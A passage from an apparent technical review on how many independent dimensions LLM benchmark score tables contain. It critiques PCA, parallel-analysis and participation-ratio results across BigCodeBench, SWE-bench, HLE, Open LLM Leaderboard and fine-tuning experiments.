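Pass/fail data can contain a second component even when the tasks measure only one ability. Tasks of similar difficulty correlate more strongly than tasks of different difficulty, so PCA produces a second component that contrasts easy tasks with hard ones, which psychologists call a difficulty factor. Parallel analysis can count this factor as a real dimension because shuffling each task's results removes all the correlations between tasks, including those caused by the general ability.

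In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) asked 24 models 500 MMLU questions, repeating each with the answer options in four different positions, and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right every time. The models differed on 391 of the questions. If those questions were unrelated, the largest eigenvalue in a table of this size should be about 25.4. The second eigenvalue was 29.0 in the real data and typically 28.2 in data that Ali simulated from a single skill. Comparing the real data with unrelated questions would therefore have suggested a second dimension, even though one skill is enough to explain the second eigenvalue.

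The size of this artefact depends on how strongly the tasks correlate. Suppose pass rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100% and all tasks depend equally on one normally distributed ability. Then the difficulty factor has about ρ/6 times the variance of PC1, where ρ is the tetrachoric correlation between any two tasks.

For BigCodeBench, the PC1 share implies a ρ of about 0.3, and the difficulty factor would explain about 0.8% of the variance. That is below the 1.2% that chance alone can produce in a table of that shape, and well below the 3.8% that PC2 explains. For SWE-bench Verified, ρ would be about 0.6 and the difficulty factor would explain 3.6%, twice what chance can produce. Parallel analysis keeps four components for this benchmark, and one of them could easily be difficulty.

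Answer formats can also create components. When Ali used only the original order of the options, the second component followed the letter of the correct answer. After Ali reordered the options, a question's loading resembled the earlier loadings of questions whose correct answer had been at its new letter (correlations of 0.60 to 0.64) and barely resembled its own earlier loading (−0.06 to 0.16). Much of this effect came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time.

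The correct answers were spread almost evenly over the four letters, so a model's preference for one letter hardly changes its expected score on the whole test. Averaging would have helped here by removing this component.

Once Ali required a correct answer in every position, only marginal evidence for a second dimension remained. It disappeared when Ali kept only one model from each group of closely related releases. But with 24 models, the test could easily miss a real second skill. In simulations, it detected a second skill in science and mathematics over 90% of the time if that skill was as strong as the first, but only about 20% of the time if it was half as strong.

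### How many of BigCodeBench's dimensions are real?

Eight or nine BigCodeBench components exceed chance, but the last ones barely do. Sha and Zhao compared the components with 100 shuffled copies of the data and found that PC1 was 12 times as large as chance would produce, while PC8 was only 1.03 times as large.

Sha and Zhao conclude that two or three dimensions are reliably reproducible, though the split-half results described earlier support two at most. Small components are also hard to detect with that test because each half has only about 76 models. In a half that size, chance alone can produce a component with about 2.1% of the variance, compared with 1.2% in the full data. PC3 accounts for 2.2% and PC4 for 1.5%, so both may be real but too small to detect in half the data.

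Larger tables can support more factors. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) fitted a factor model for pass/fail data to the answers of 5,055 models on 858 questions from six benchmarks. It used three factors, and with that number the results stayed stable across random splits. Each half of that table would have about 2,500 models, more than 30 times as many as in the BigCodeBench test. However, the questions came from benchmarks on different subjects, so the result does not show how many factors a single domain has.

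Sha and Zhao also checked how many components are needed to reproduce the overall ranking of models on BigCodeBench. Three were enough for a Kendall's τ of 0.997, which means that only about 17 of the 11,628 pairs of models changed order. This is useful for ranking models, but it is a weak test of dimensionality because the ranking depends only on each model's overall pass rate, which is a single number even if the benchmark measures many abilities.

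BigCodeBench appears to have a general dimension, probably a second one, and possibly up to six more that results from 153 models cannot confirm. That is more dimensions than most single-domain tables of averages show, but far fewer than 29.

### Do topic labels predict the dimensions?

BFCL sorts its questions about calling software functions into 20 categories. Sha and Zhao correlated the category scores of 109 models and grouped the most strongly correlated categories into seven clusters. The largest covers requests that need several functions, and another covers conversations with several turns. Simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript fell into one cluster, with correlations of up to 0.84. But across individual questions, the first principal component (PC1) alone explains 81% of the variance.

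The seven groups don't correspond to seven dimensions, because the number of groups depends on where the analyst stops merging, and scores in different groups can still correlate. The fall in PC2's share mentioned earlier, from 26% among category averages to 5% among single questions, is a better comparison.

Differences in category size could produce such a drop. In a table of category averages, a category with ten questions can count as much as one with two hundred. Suppose 15 of the 20 categories measure one ability and the other 5 measure an unrelated one, but those 5 contain 5% of the questions. Ignoring noise, the second ability would account for 25% of the variance among standardised category averages and 5% among questions. Both figures are valid, and the choice between them depends on whether categories or questions should count equally.

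An 81% share for PC1 is also surprisingly high for pass/fail data, because it requires most models to pass nearly every question or fail nearly every question. If half the models passed each question 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, PC1 would explain 81% of the variance. Since function calls have to follow an exact format, BFCL's PC1 may partly separate models that produce valid calls from models that don't. This could also explain why one of the categories on irrelevant functions, where the correct response is to make no call, correlates negatively with most others.

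For MMLU-Pro, aggregation instead lowers the ratio, from 6.8 for single questions to 1.1 for its 14 subjects. The subject averages have a mean correlation of 0.95, and 14 columns that all correlate at 0.95 have a ratio of 14/(1 + 13 × 0.95²), or 1.1. Each subject has hundreds of questions, so averaging removes nearly all the noise and leaves the ability that the subjects share. Sha and Zhao warn that averages inflate the number of dimensions, which happens in BFCL because averaging gives small, unusual categories more weight. In MMLU-Pro, removing noise has the larger effect.

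Sha and Zhao tested the effect of topic more directly on BigCodeBench. The ratio was about 18 for 100 tasks that all use pandas, a data analysis library, and about 19 for 100 tasks drawn from seven libraries. By the formula above, these ratios correspond to typical correlations of about 0.20 between two pandas tasks and 0.19 between tasks from different libraries. The ratio fell to about 10 when they instead chose the 100 tasks with the most similar patterns of passes and failures.

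Shared libraries, difficulty and solution length together explained only 10.6% of the variation in how strongly pairs of tasks correlate. Sha and Zhao attribute the other 89% to the logical structure of the tasks, such as the algorithms they require, but they did not measure that structure. Some of the 89% must be noise, because with 153 models each correlation has a standard error of about 0.08, which is large relative to the average absolute correlation of 0.13. The experiment shows that shared libraries are a poor predictor of which tasks correlate, but it does not identify a better one.

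Benchmark labels are also only a partial guide. When Hardy and colleagues randomly reassigned questions to the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, their more flexible factor models still fitted well. Some pairs of questions also remained correlated under every structure they tried, which suggests that questions with different benchmark labels share formats or other similarities.

The share of item-level variance explained by the first principal component (PC1) can differ greatly between subjects. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) ran item-level PCA within MMLU subjects on about 6,500 models. For nearly all of them, it used the probability the model gave to the correct answer, which keeps more information than a right-or-wrong score. PC1 explained 64% of the variance in high school psychology, 26% in abstract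 algebra and 21% in high school mathematics.

The low shares in mathematics may reflect guessing rather than a larger number of abilities. In high school mathematics, stronger models were no better than weaker ones on 121 of the 270 questions, so many answers were probably guesses. But PC2 has an eigenvalue of about 30, while sampling noise would produce at most about 1.4, so PC2 reflects something systematic. One possible cause is a bias toward certain answer letters, which would matter most on questions a model cannot solve.

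### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains 2,500 expert-written questions in eight domains, including mathematics, chemistry and the humanities. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (July 2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, tested whether these domains correspond to separate abilities. They started with the 513 multiple-choice questions without images and dropped 85 that no model answered correctly. Their final dataset covered 428 questions and 29 models.

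Sharma and colleagues treated each question as a point whose coordinates are the 29 models' results, and ran PCA on the points. If a domain has its own ability, its questions should lie close together. Domain labels explained 3.5% of the variance in the first three components. Random labels would explain about 7/427, or 1.6%, but this form of PCA doesn't remove differences in difficulty between domains, so domain labels could explain more than that even if there were only one ability. They therefore simulated datasets with one ability and the same question difficulties as the real data. In these, the labels explained 3.1% on average and more than 4.2% only one time in twenty, so 3.5% is no evidence of domain structure.

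Another of their tests, however, gave evidence against a single ability. They calculated each model's accuracy in every domain and correlated the model rankings for all 28 pairs of domains. The median correlation was 0.43, compared with 0.68 in the one-ability simulations. Only 0.6% of the simulations gave a value that low, a result that would remain significant after correcting for the four tests they ran. Dividing 0.43 by 0.68 gives 0.63 as a rough estimate of how strongly performance in different domains would correlate without sampling noise.

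When Sharma and colleagues simulated two or three abilities, each covering several domains, the clustering test was more sensitive than the ranking test. It detected abilities that correlated at 0.8 in 79% of datasets, and almost always detected abilities that correlated at 0.5. Domain differences large enough to lower the ranking correlation to 0.43 should therefore have shown up in the clustering test too. This is evidence against the explanation that domain differences are visible in averages but too small to see in single questions.

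Both results can hold if the second dimension cuts across domains. Suppose half the questions in every domain require calculation and half require recall, and these are separate abilities. Then two chemistry questions are no more alike than a chemistry question and a biology question, so the domain labels explain nothing. But several domains in this subset are small, with 18 questions in engineering, 22 in chemistry and 26 in physics. By chance, one might contain mostly calculation and another mostly recall, and models would rank differently on the two. Similarities in answer letter or question style could have the same effect. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would miss such factors.

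Another possible structure has eight separate domain abilities. The simulations did not include this structure, and the first three components might capture little of it.

The results therefore show that the domain labels poorly describe how models differ, but they do not establish the paper's claim that a single general reasoning factor dominates HLE, because the questions may still have more than one dimension. An earlier version by Sharma and colleagues went further and attributed 99.8% of the questions' common variance to one factor. That figure came from a formula that assumes a single factor and approaches 100% for any long test. It would give 98.8% even if each of 428 questions loaded only 0.4 on the factor.

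Data from 29 models make large, domain-wide differences unlikely, at least for groups of domains like those in the simulations. Abilities that correlate at 0.9 remain possible, because the clustering test detected them only about a third of the time. Dimensions that don't follow the labels would be even harder to find. With 29 models and 428 unrelated questions, chance alone produces a component with about 5.5% of the variance, so a smaller real dimension could not be distinguished from noise. With 300 models, the chance component would have 1.1% of the variance. Adding questions would help much less, because with 29 models the largest chance component cannot fall below 1/29 of the variance, or 3.4%.

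## Does the number of dimensions depend on which models are compared?

The number of dimensions can double when the set of models changes, even if the benchmarks stay the same. Some of these changes may be real, because stronger or newer models can differ from one another in new ways. But the number also rises when the models are closer in general ability. Most published comparisons of strong with weak models, or new with old, don't separate the two effects.

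### How a narrow range raises the count

Suppose six benchmarks each measure one general ability plus independent noise with a variance of 1. If ability has a variance of 9 across the models, any two benchmarks correlate at 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, PC1 explains 92% of the variance, and the participation ratio is 1.2. If the comparison includes only models of similar ability, so that the variance of ability falls to 1, the correlations drop to 0.5, PC1's share drops to 58%, and the participation ratio rises to 2.7. The benchmarks still measure one ability with the same amount of noise, so the change comes entirely from the narrower range of models, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

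The number of components under the 90% rule changes even more, from one to five. Parallel analysis gives one component in both cases, provided there are enough models.

Both groups are realistic. On a 200-question test with an average score of 75%, sampling error is about 3 points, so the first group's true scores would have a standard deviation of 9 points and the second group's 3 points. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found that the five best coding models were within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified. With 500 tasks and scores near 80%, sampling error alone is about 1.8 points, so their order on that benchmark is very weak evidence of which model is better.

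Across all 34 models in Amin's data, SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond scores correlate at 0.72. The fitted line rises by 0.51 GPQA points per SWE-bench point, with a typical residual of 8.2 points. These figures imply that the SWE-bench scores have a standard deviation of about 17 points. In a subset of models whose SWE-bench scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, the same line and scatter would give a correlation of only 0.30.

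### The stronger half of a leaderboard

For several sets of models, Wang compared the full set with its stronger half, which the paper calls the frontier. The last column of the table, added for this report, shows the ratio the stronger half would have if all the benchmarks measured a single normally distributed ability equally well, plus independent noise.

| Benchmarks | Models (all, stronger half) | Ratio, all | Ratio, stronger half | Expected from one ability |
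|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 (6) | 458, 229 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Versions 1 and 2 combined (12) | 295, 148 | 2.1 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| LiveBench tasks (7) | 37, 19 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI collection (31) | 49, 25 | 7.1 | 5.7 | about 12 |

For the six-benchmark leaderboard, a participation ratio of 1.88 corresponds to a correlation of 0.66 between every pair of benchmarks. If the models' mean scores are normally distributed, keeping only the stronger half of the models removes 64% of the variance in those means but doesn't change how much each model's scores vary across benchmarks. The correlation between benchmarks therefore falls to 0.38, which raises the ratio to 3.5.

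The observed rise in the first three rows is smaller than this calculation predicts, or only slightly larger. For the 12 benchmarks, the prediction of 4.5 lies within Wang's 95% interval of 4.15 to 5.20. Therefore, the higher ratios are not evidence that strong models differ in more ways than weak ones.

They could still describe real differences, because the "noise" in the calculation includes both sampling error and stable skills that only one benchmark measures. When general ability varies less, these make up a larger share of the variance.

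A better sign of a second dimension is that parallel analysis keeps two components for the stronger half of the models on the 12 benchmarks, but only one for all the models. If there were only one ability, every eigenvalue after the first would be about 0.6 in the stronger half, and sampling error would raise the largest of them to about 1.0, which is too small for parallel analysis to keep a second component. However, the second dimension may be just as large among all the models, where general ability accounts for so much of the variance that parallel analysis misses it.

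Wang also computed the ratio for progressively smaller top slices of the full leaderboard of 4,576 models. It was 1.78 for all models, 2.45 for the top half, 3.17 for the top fifth and 3.94 for the top tenth. A single ability would give 3.3, 4.5 and 5.1 for the three slices. The observed ratios rise more slowly, perhaps because the best models are further apart than a normal distribution implies.

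The LiveBench slice has too few models to support a conclusion. Seven unrelated tasks scored on 19 models would give a participation ratio of about 5.1, not far above the observed 4.7, and parallel analysis keeps no components. The estimate also lies above its bootstrap interval of 3.10 to 4.60. Wang attributes this to small-sample inflation, but small samples lower the ratio, because chance correlations add to the sum of squares in its denominator. Bootstrap samples repeat some models and omit others, which lowers the ratio further and probably explains why the interval lies below the estimate.

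The same effect can make a slice look lower-rank than the full table. When Sha and Zhao reduced BigCodeBench from 153 models to 10, its ratio fell from 29 to 7. The earlier single-task formula, 1/T + q + 1/N, predicts a ratio of about 8 for ten models of the same kind.

Having fewer models also accounts for much of the fall in the Epoch AI data. Halving the number of models at random would lower the ratio from 7.1 to about 6.2, and the observed value is 5.7. But range restriction should have raised the ratio, so something else must also have lowered it. The most likely cause is missing data, which Wang filled in with benchmark averages. In a group of strong models, most real scores are above average and every filled-in score is exactly average, so two benchmarks with gaps for the same models will appear correlated. Wang calls the Epoch AI estimates "indicative, not definitive", and the part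 of the table with no gaps has only four benchmarks.

Differences in model size are a major reason for the wide range on open-weight leaderboards. Kearns found that the dominant factor on the Open LLM Leaderboard looks like a proxy for size. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that adjusting for size lowered the average correlation in Kearns's data from 0.64 to 0.48. For a large number of equally correlated tasks, that drop would raise the ratio from 2.4 to 4.3. In the stronger half of Wang's 12-benchmark table, where the range is already narrow, adjusting for size raised the ratio only from 4.80 to 5.11.

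### Groups of models with similar totals

Sha and Zhao sorted the 4,576 models by composite score and computed the ratio in overlapping groups of 500. It was 2.65 among the weakest models, fell to 1.40 in the upper middle and rose again to 2.52 at the top. This rise is too large to be explained by sampling variation. In repeated samples of 300 models, the ratio averaged 1.60 in the upper middle and 2.68 at the top, and the 95% interval for the difference was 0.81 to 1.35.

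Range restriction alone would not produce this pattern. The models are sorted by composite score, so those in each group have similar totals. If six benchmarks measured one ability plus independent noise, and all the models had the same total, a model above average on one benchmark would have to be below average on others. Every pair of benchmarks would correlate at −0.2, and the ratio would be 5. The observed ratios are much lower, so either the models in each group differ along a few strong directions or some benchmarks have far more spread than others.

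To test whether spread explains the decline, Sha and Zhao standardised each benchmark within each group. The downward trend became stronger, with Kendall's τ going from −0.42 to −0.72. They conclude that scores become more positively correlated as models get stronger.

That does not follow from the ratio, which depends on squared correlations, so a correlation of −0.8 affects it the same way as 0.8. If totals barely vary within a group, the covariances between benchmarks must be negative on average. For example, some models in a group might be tuned to follow instructions and do well on IFEval, while others do better on the remaining five benchmarks. This trade-off could bring the group's ratio close to 1. The signs of the correlations within each group would show whether this happened.

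The two papers also give different ratios for nearly the same models. Sha and Zhao get 2.52 for the top 500, and Wang gets 3.94 for the top tenth, about 458 models. This is probably because Wang uses correlations, while Sha and Zhao's main analysis apparently leaves the scores unstandardised.

### The reversal between MATH and MuSR

Among the 188 models with subtask scores, Sha and Zhao found a rank correlation of −0.64 between MATH and MuSR, with a 95% interval of −0.71 to −0.54. In the full population of 4,576 models, the correlation is about +0.5. Six of the 15 benchmark pairs have clearly negative correlations in the subset, while all 15 have positive correlations in the full population.

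Mixing models of different sizes can reverse a correlation, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at −0.6 among models of the same size, but larger models do better on both. If each benchmark's variance between sizes is 2.2 times its variance within a size, the overall correlation is (2.2 − 0.6)/(2.2 + 1), or +0.5.

Sha and Zhao's own figures cast doubt on their claim that differences in size largely explain the reversal. In the example, adjusting for size would restore the −0.6. In the real data, adjusting for parameter count leaves a correlation of +0.32 across the 3,502 leaderboard models of known size, and −0.63 in the subset. Within the subset, the correlation is −0.68 for models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and −0.30 for larger ones. The correlation among models of similar size therefore depends on whether they are in the subset.

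How the 188 models were selected is a more likely cause. Sha and Zhao note that the subset over-represents well-known models. If models become well known by scoring well overall, selection alone creates a trade-off, because among models with similar totals, a higher MATH score goes with a lower MuSR score. If scores were normally distributed with a correlation of +0.5, keeping only the 188 models with the highest totals on the two benchmarks would change the correlation to about −0.43. The rest of the gap could come from how developers trained these models, or from the subset containing many variants of a few base models.

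The subtest results within MATH, GPQA, MuSR and BBH all come from the same 188 models. If the selection of these models narrowed their range of general ability, it would have raised the participation ratios. In that case, the ratio of 1.3 for MATH would be stronger evidence of a single dimension than it first appears, and the ratio of 4.4 for BBH would be weaker evidence of several.

### Does the count change over time?

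Average solve rates rose from 25% to 66% over the period in which developers submitted the 134 agents in the SWE-bench Verified data. Sha and Zhao report that the participation ratio fell by 28% over the same period, although one of their figures gives 17%. A pass/fail result has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the share of agents that pass, so a task's variance is 0.25 when half of them pass but less than 0.05 when 95% do. As agents improve, the tasks that nearly all of them solve come to have little effect on the ratio.

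To check for this, Sha and Zhao kept only the 70 tasks whose variance changed by less than 20% between early and late agents. The decline disappeared, and the ratio moved between 13.6 and 18.2 without a trend. But these tasks are unusual, because the formula for single tasks gives a ratio of about 7 for 70 random tasks from this benchmark. Some of them probably kept the same variance because better agents were no more likely to solve them, which means they depend little on general ability. The check suggests that the decline comes from tasks becoming easy, but it cannot rule out that agents also became more alike on typical tasks.

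By contrast, Krakauer claims that the general factor weakened when reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 arrived. On four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval), PC1 explains 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from April to September 2024, and 64% among four later models.

The last figure is not evidence of a change, because data from four models have at most three components after centring, and PC1 would explain a little over 60% of the variance on average even if the four benchmarks were unrelated. Correcting the scaling error described earlier lowers the second eigenvalue that Krakauer reports for this group from 1.88 to 1.41.

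The fall from 92% to 80%, which comes from slightly larger groups, could be due to range restriction. If the four benchmarks measure a single ability with constant noise, a 43% drop in the standard deviation of ability would be enough to produce it. That is plausible, because the later group covers half a year instead of a whole one, and by then many models were close to the maximum on GSM8K and MMLU. Krakauer attributes a similar fall, from 92% to 77% on five benchmarks with seven models in each period, to real divergence between designs. There are too few models to distinguish the two explanations. Parallel analysis finds no second component in either period.

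As Krakauer adds models to the pool in order of release, PC1's share of the variance on the four benchmarks stays above 90%, because the older, weaker models keep the range of scores wide. Removing a linear time trend from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks lowers PC1's share from 90% to 77%. Part of the general factor in such tables is therefore the difference between old and new models.

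### Models of 2026

Zhu runs a more recent test with more data, using July 6, 2026 scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models itself under uniform conditions. The main analysis covers 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks is positively correlated, and the mean correlation is 0.79. PC1 explains 79.4% of the variance, and both parallel analysis and the Kaiser rule keep one factor.

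That PC1 share implies a participation ratio of at most 1.6, far below the 4.8 for the stronger half of Wang's 12-benchmark table. Recent models can evidently still produce a nearly one-dimensional table. The 96 configurations probably cover a wide range of ability, since release date explains half of the variance in the first of Zhu's three factors. That factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks share. Adjusting for release date lowered this by 14.9 percentage points, similar to the 13-point fall in PC1 that Krakauer found with older models.

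Zhu also tested whether more factors improve predictions. Four of the 12 benchmarks are meant to reflect paid professional work or tool use over many steps. Zhu used linear methods to predict each of these four from the other 11 benchmarks, summarised as either one factor or three. Using three factors instead of one lowered the squared error by about 4% of a benchmark's variance (95% interval 2% to 6%). Two, four and five factors also did better than one. The single factor did better with methods based on decision trees, but those methods were less accurate overall. These results suggest a modest second dimension that parallel analysis missed.

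PC1 can explain much less of the variance in agent benchmark scores. *Messier* (2026) estimated the ability of 55 models in five groups of tasks, including programming, office workflows and operating graphical interfaces. PC1 explained 54.8% of the variance, and it took three components to reach 80%. When the analysis used individual benchmarks and ranked the models within each, PC1 explained only 25.0% to 33.5%, depending on the minimum number of models required per benchmark.

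Agent tasks may depend on more varied skills, but noise and missing scores could also explain much of the difference. A model needs only 30 trials to enter a group in *Messier*, and a 50% success rate over 30 trials has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. In the analysis of individual benchmarks, a model could qualify with results on only two.

### Near-duplicate models

Public leaderboards contain many fine-tunes, which are base models that someone has trained further. A fine-tune often has almost the same scores as its base model, so a leaderboard can have far fewer independent models than rows.

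Suppose six benchmarks are unrelated, and a table of 500 models consists of fifty near-copies of each of ten base models. The participation ratio would be about 3.8, as it would for the ten base models alone, whereas 500 independent models would give about 5.9. The copies would therefore make the benchmarks look more closely related than they are. Parallel analysis would also keep components that reflect only accidental similarities among the ten base models. It would use a threshold of about 1.2, the highest eigenvalue expected by chance for 500 independent models, but with ten models the highest eigenvalue is usually above 2 by chance.

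Near-duplicate models can also raise the ratio. Fine-tunes of one base have similar general ability, so their scores differ mostly because of noise and the extra training. Wang sorted the 148 stronger models on the 12 benchmarks into 96 families by name and kept the best model from each. The ratio fell from 4.80 to 4.33, and having fewer models explains less than 0.1 of that drop. Sorting by name misses fine-tunes released under new names, so the full effect may be larger.

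Duplicates also affect tests that split the models into groups. If two fine-tunes of the same base model fall in different halves of a split, a component that describes only that base model can appear in both halves and look reproducible. Zhu's configurations raise the same problem because one model at two reasoning settings counts as two rows. If one row is used to fit a prediction and the other to test it, extra factors may seem to improve the prediction only because they identify the model. Keeping all versions of a base model on the same side of every split avoids this.

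## What do the second and third components measure?

Analysts name a component by looking at the benchmarks and models at its two ends. PC1 is usually easy to name because nearly every benchmark loads on it with the same sign. The names for PC2 vary between leaderboards, and PC3's direction is often too unstable to name. The best evidence is from an experiment that gave many models the same preparation for each test. Its results suggest that much of the variation outside PC1 reflects what developers chose to train their models on.

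### What PCA imposes on PC2

The sign of a component is arbitrary, because multiplying all its loadings and model scores by −1 fits the data equally well. The models with the highest PC2 scores could therefore just as well have the lowest.

PC2 must also contrast some benchmarks with others. The products of the PC1 and PC2 loadings must add up to zero, so if every benchmark loads positively on PC1, some must load negatively on PC2. If mathematics loads negatively, models with high PC2 scores tend to do worse at it than their general level would predict, though they may still be good at it.

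If the two clusters of three tests in the earlier counting example measure coding and mathematics, PC1 adds up all six scores and PC2 is coding minus mathematics. A model has a PC2 score of 1.22 if it is one standard deviation above average on the coding tests and average on the mathematics tests, or if it is average on the coding tests and one standard deviation below average on the mathematics tests. The tests correlate at 0.9 within a cluster and 0.7 between clusters, so without noise the two abilities would correlate at 0.7/0.9, or 0.78. PCA cannot return the two abilities as components, because components have to be uncorrelated, so it returns their sum and difference.

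Sampling error can mix components that explain similar amounts of variance. With n models and normally distributed scores, it typically rotates a component with eigenvalue λ towards one with eigenvalue μ by about √(λμ/n)/|λ − μ| radians. In the fine-tuning experiment described below, which has 61 models, PC2 explains 13% of the variance, PC3 4% and PC4 3%. The formula gives a rotation of about 6 degrees between PC2 and PC3, and about 25 degrees between PC3 and PC4. PC2 therefore has a fairly definite direction in those data, but an interpretation of PC3 might not hold in a new sample of models. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the models are related.

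### A general factor without a general ability

A large PC1 can come from many independent skills rather than a single underlying ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this point about human intelligence in 1916. Suppose there are 100 independent skills, and each benchmark depends equally on a random 80 of them. Two benchmarks then share about 64 skills, so their scores correlate at about 64/80, or 0.8. With three such benchmarks, PC1 would explain about 87% of the variance, as it would if they all measured one ability with some noise.

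Benchmarks can correlate even if they share no skills. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* described two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but customers want all of them, so developers work on them all. A developer with more money and data would then produce models that are better at law, coding and mathematics, and PCA would return a general factor.

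In the contingent world, better coding would not improve mathematics unless developers also trained for mathematics. Epoch AI suggests testing this by building a benchmark for an unusual skill that no developer has trained for and checking whether scores still correlate with general capability. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the training data contain, so they can't tell which skills are unusual for a model.

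### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI applied PCA to the data behind its capability index, which combines 39 benchmarks. It kept benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. PC1 explained about half of the variance. The article gives no share for PC2 and calls it "borderline significant" compared with random data. These are the benchmarks with the largest PC2 loadings:

| Benchmark | Task | PC2 loading |
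|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | operating a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | operating a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | answering questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | predicting simple physics from images | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

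The article's author first interpreted a high score on the second component (PC2) as a sign that a model was good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps at mathematics. A colleague said it simply showed that the model was Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five highest PC2 scores all belong to Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest all belong to OpenAI models.

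The evidence for the mathematics part of this interpretation is weak. FrontierMath Tier 4 accounts for only 7% of the component's squared loadings, compared with 54% for the four agentic benchmarks and 20% for the two visual ones.

"Claude" and "agentic tasks against vision" can both be correct labels for the component, because the first describes the models at its ends and the second describes the benchmarks. Epoch AI takes the pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Repeating the PCA without the Claude models would test whether the contrast goes beyond one developer. If agentic and visual benchmarks still lay at opposite ends, the component would describe a wider difference between models.

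Missing scores may also have shaped this component. Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average of the scores of the five most similar models. If the same few models were the only ones that had taken two benchmarks, the filled-in scores on both would come from those models, with the same weights. A chance similarity between a few real scores would then spread through the scores on both benchmarks and could look like a shared dimension. Comparing the result with random data that has no gaps would not reveal this.

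### Long context and coding against search and mathematics

Zeng and Papailiopoulos interpret PC2 in their 84 by 133 matrix as a split between domains. Four of the five benchmarks at one end test coding or the use of long documents (MRCR v1, BigCodeBench, RepoQA and MBPP+). The other end includes two tests of web search by agents (xbench-DeepSearch and BrowseComp-ZH) and two mathematics competitions (AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026). The fifth benchmark at each end fits this interpretation less well. One is a composite index of general ability, and the other is CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark.

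In an earlier analysis by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), by contrast, PC2 emphasised mathematics and coding benchmarks and PC3 mostly reflected programming, according to Zeng and Papailiopoulos's summary.

| Analysis | One end of PC2 | Other end of PC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | emphasis on mathematics and coding | |
| Epoch AI | computer use and office work; Claude models | vision, some mathematics; OpenAI models |
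| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | long context and coding; four Claude models and Llama 4 Maverick | web search and competition mathematics; four small models and GPT-5.4 |

In both recent analyses, Claude models lie at one end and mathematics at the other. Agentic benchmarks are on the Claude side in Epoch AI's data but on the opposite side in the larger matrix. The agentic tasks differ, and operating a desktop may need different skills from searching the web, so "agentic" may be too broad a label for either component. The coding side of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's PC2 only partly matches the components found in 2024, though they describe it as a match, because the 2024 component grouped coding with mathematics and theirs puts them at opposite ends.

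Comparing lists of five benchmarks is a crude test. A better test would be to correlate the scores on the two components for models that appear in two of the tables, ignoring the sign.

PC2 in the larger matrix may instead reflect the limits on scores at 0% and 100%. One end has Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, two of the weakest models on PC1, together with GPT-5.4, one of the strongest. The other end has Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.1, which are probably in the middle of the range. The limits would explain why the weakest models are grouped with one of the strongest, which a trade-off between coding and mathematics doesn't obviously explain.

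In the earlier example of an easy and a hard benchmark that measure the same ability, the standardised easy score minus the standardised hard score is −0.37 for the weakest model, 0.74 for the middle one and −0.37 for the strongest. The middle model would therefore be at one end of PC2 and the other two at the opposite end. On a plot of PC2 against PC1, the three models would form an arch.

The benchmarks also fit this pattern, since MBPP+ and BigCodeBench are older tests and the AIME and HMMT questions come from 2026 competitions. Curvature can't explain everything, because two components also gave the best predictions on the logit scale, which straightens most of the arch. But Zeng and Papailiopoulos mention no logit transformation in the step that produced these lists, so part of their "domain lean" may be a contrast between easy and hard benchmarks. Plotting the models' PC2 scores against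 their PC1 scores would show whether there is an arch. The five models with the lowest PC2 scores in Epoch AI's analysis also include both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, but that analysis used logits, so curvature is a less likely cause there.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Loadings alone can't show why models differ on PC2. One possible reason is that some developers train on many examples of a certain kind of task, so their models do well on tests of that kind regardless of general ability.

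Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this by giving every model the same preparation for each benchmark. They chose 24 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples each and 61 open-weight models from six families, with up to 14 billion parameters. They first tested every model as released. Then they fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training examples, 1,464 copies in all, and tested each copy on that benchmark's held-out questions. They trained each copy for five passes through the training data at three learning rates and used a validation set to choose which version to keep.

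| Share of variance | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 61 models, as released | 70% | 13% | 4% |
| All 61 models, fine-tuned | 86% | 7% | 2% |
| Qwen models only, as released | 74% | 9% | 5% |
| Qwen models only, fine-tuned | 93% | 2% | 1% |

Fine-tuning more than halved the share of variance outside PC1, from 30% to 14%. The average Kendall's τ between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so, ignoring ties, two benchmarks disagreed on average about the order of 24% of model pairs before fine-tuning and 12% afterwards. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

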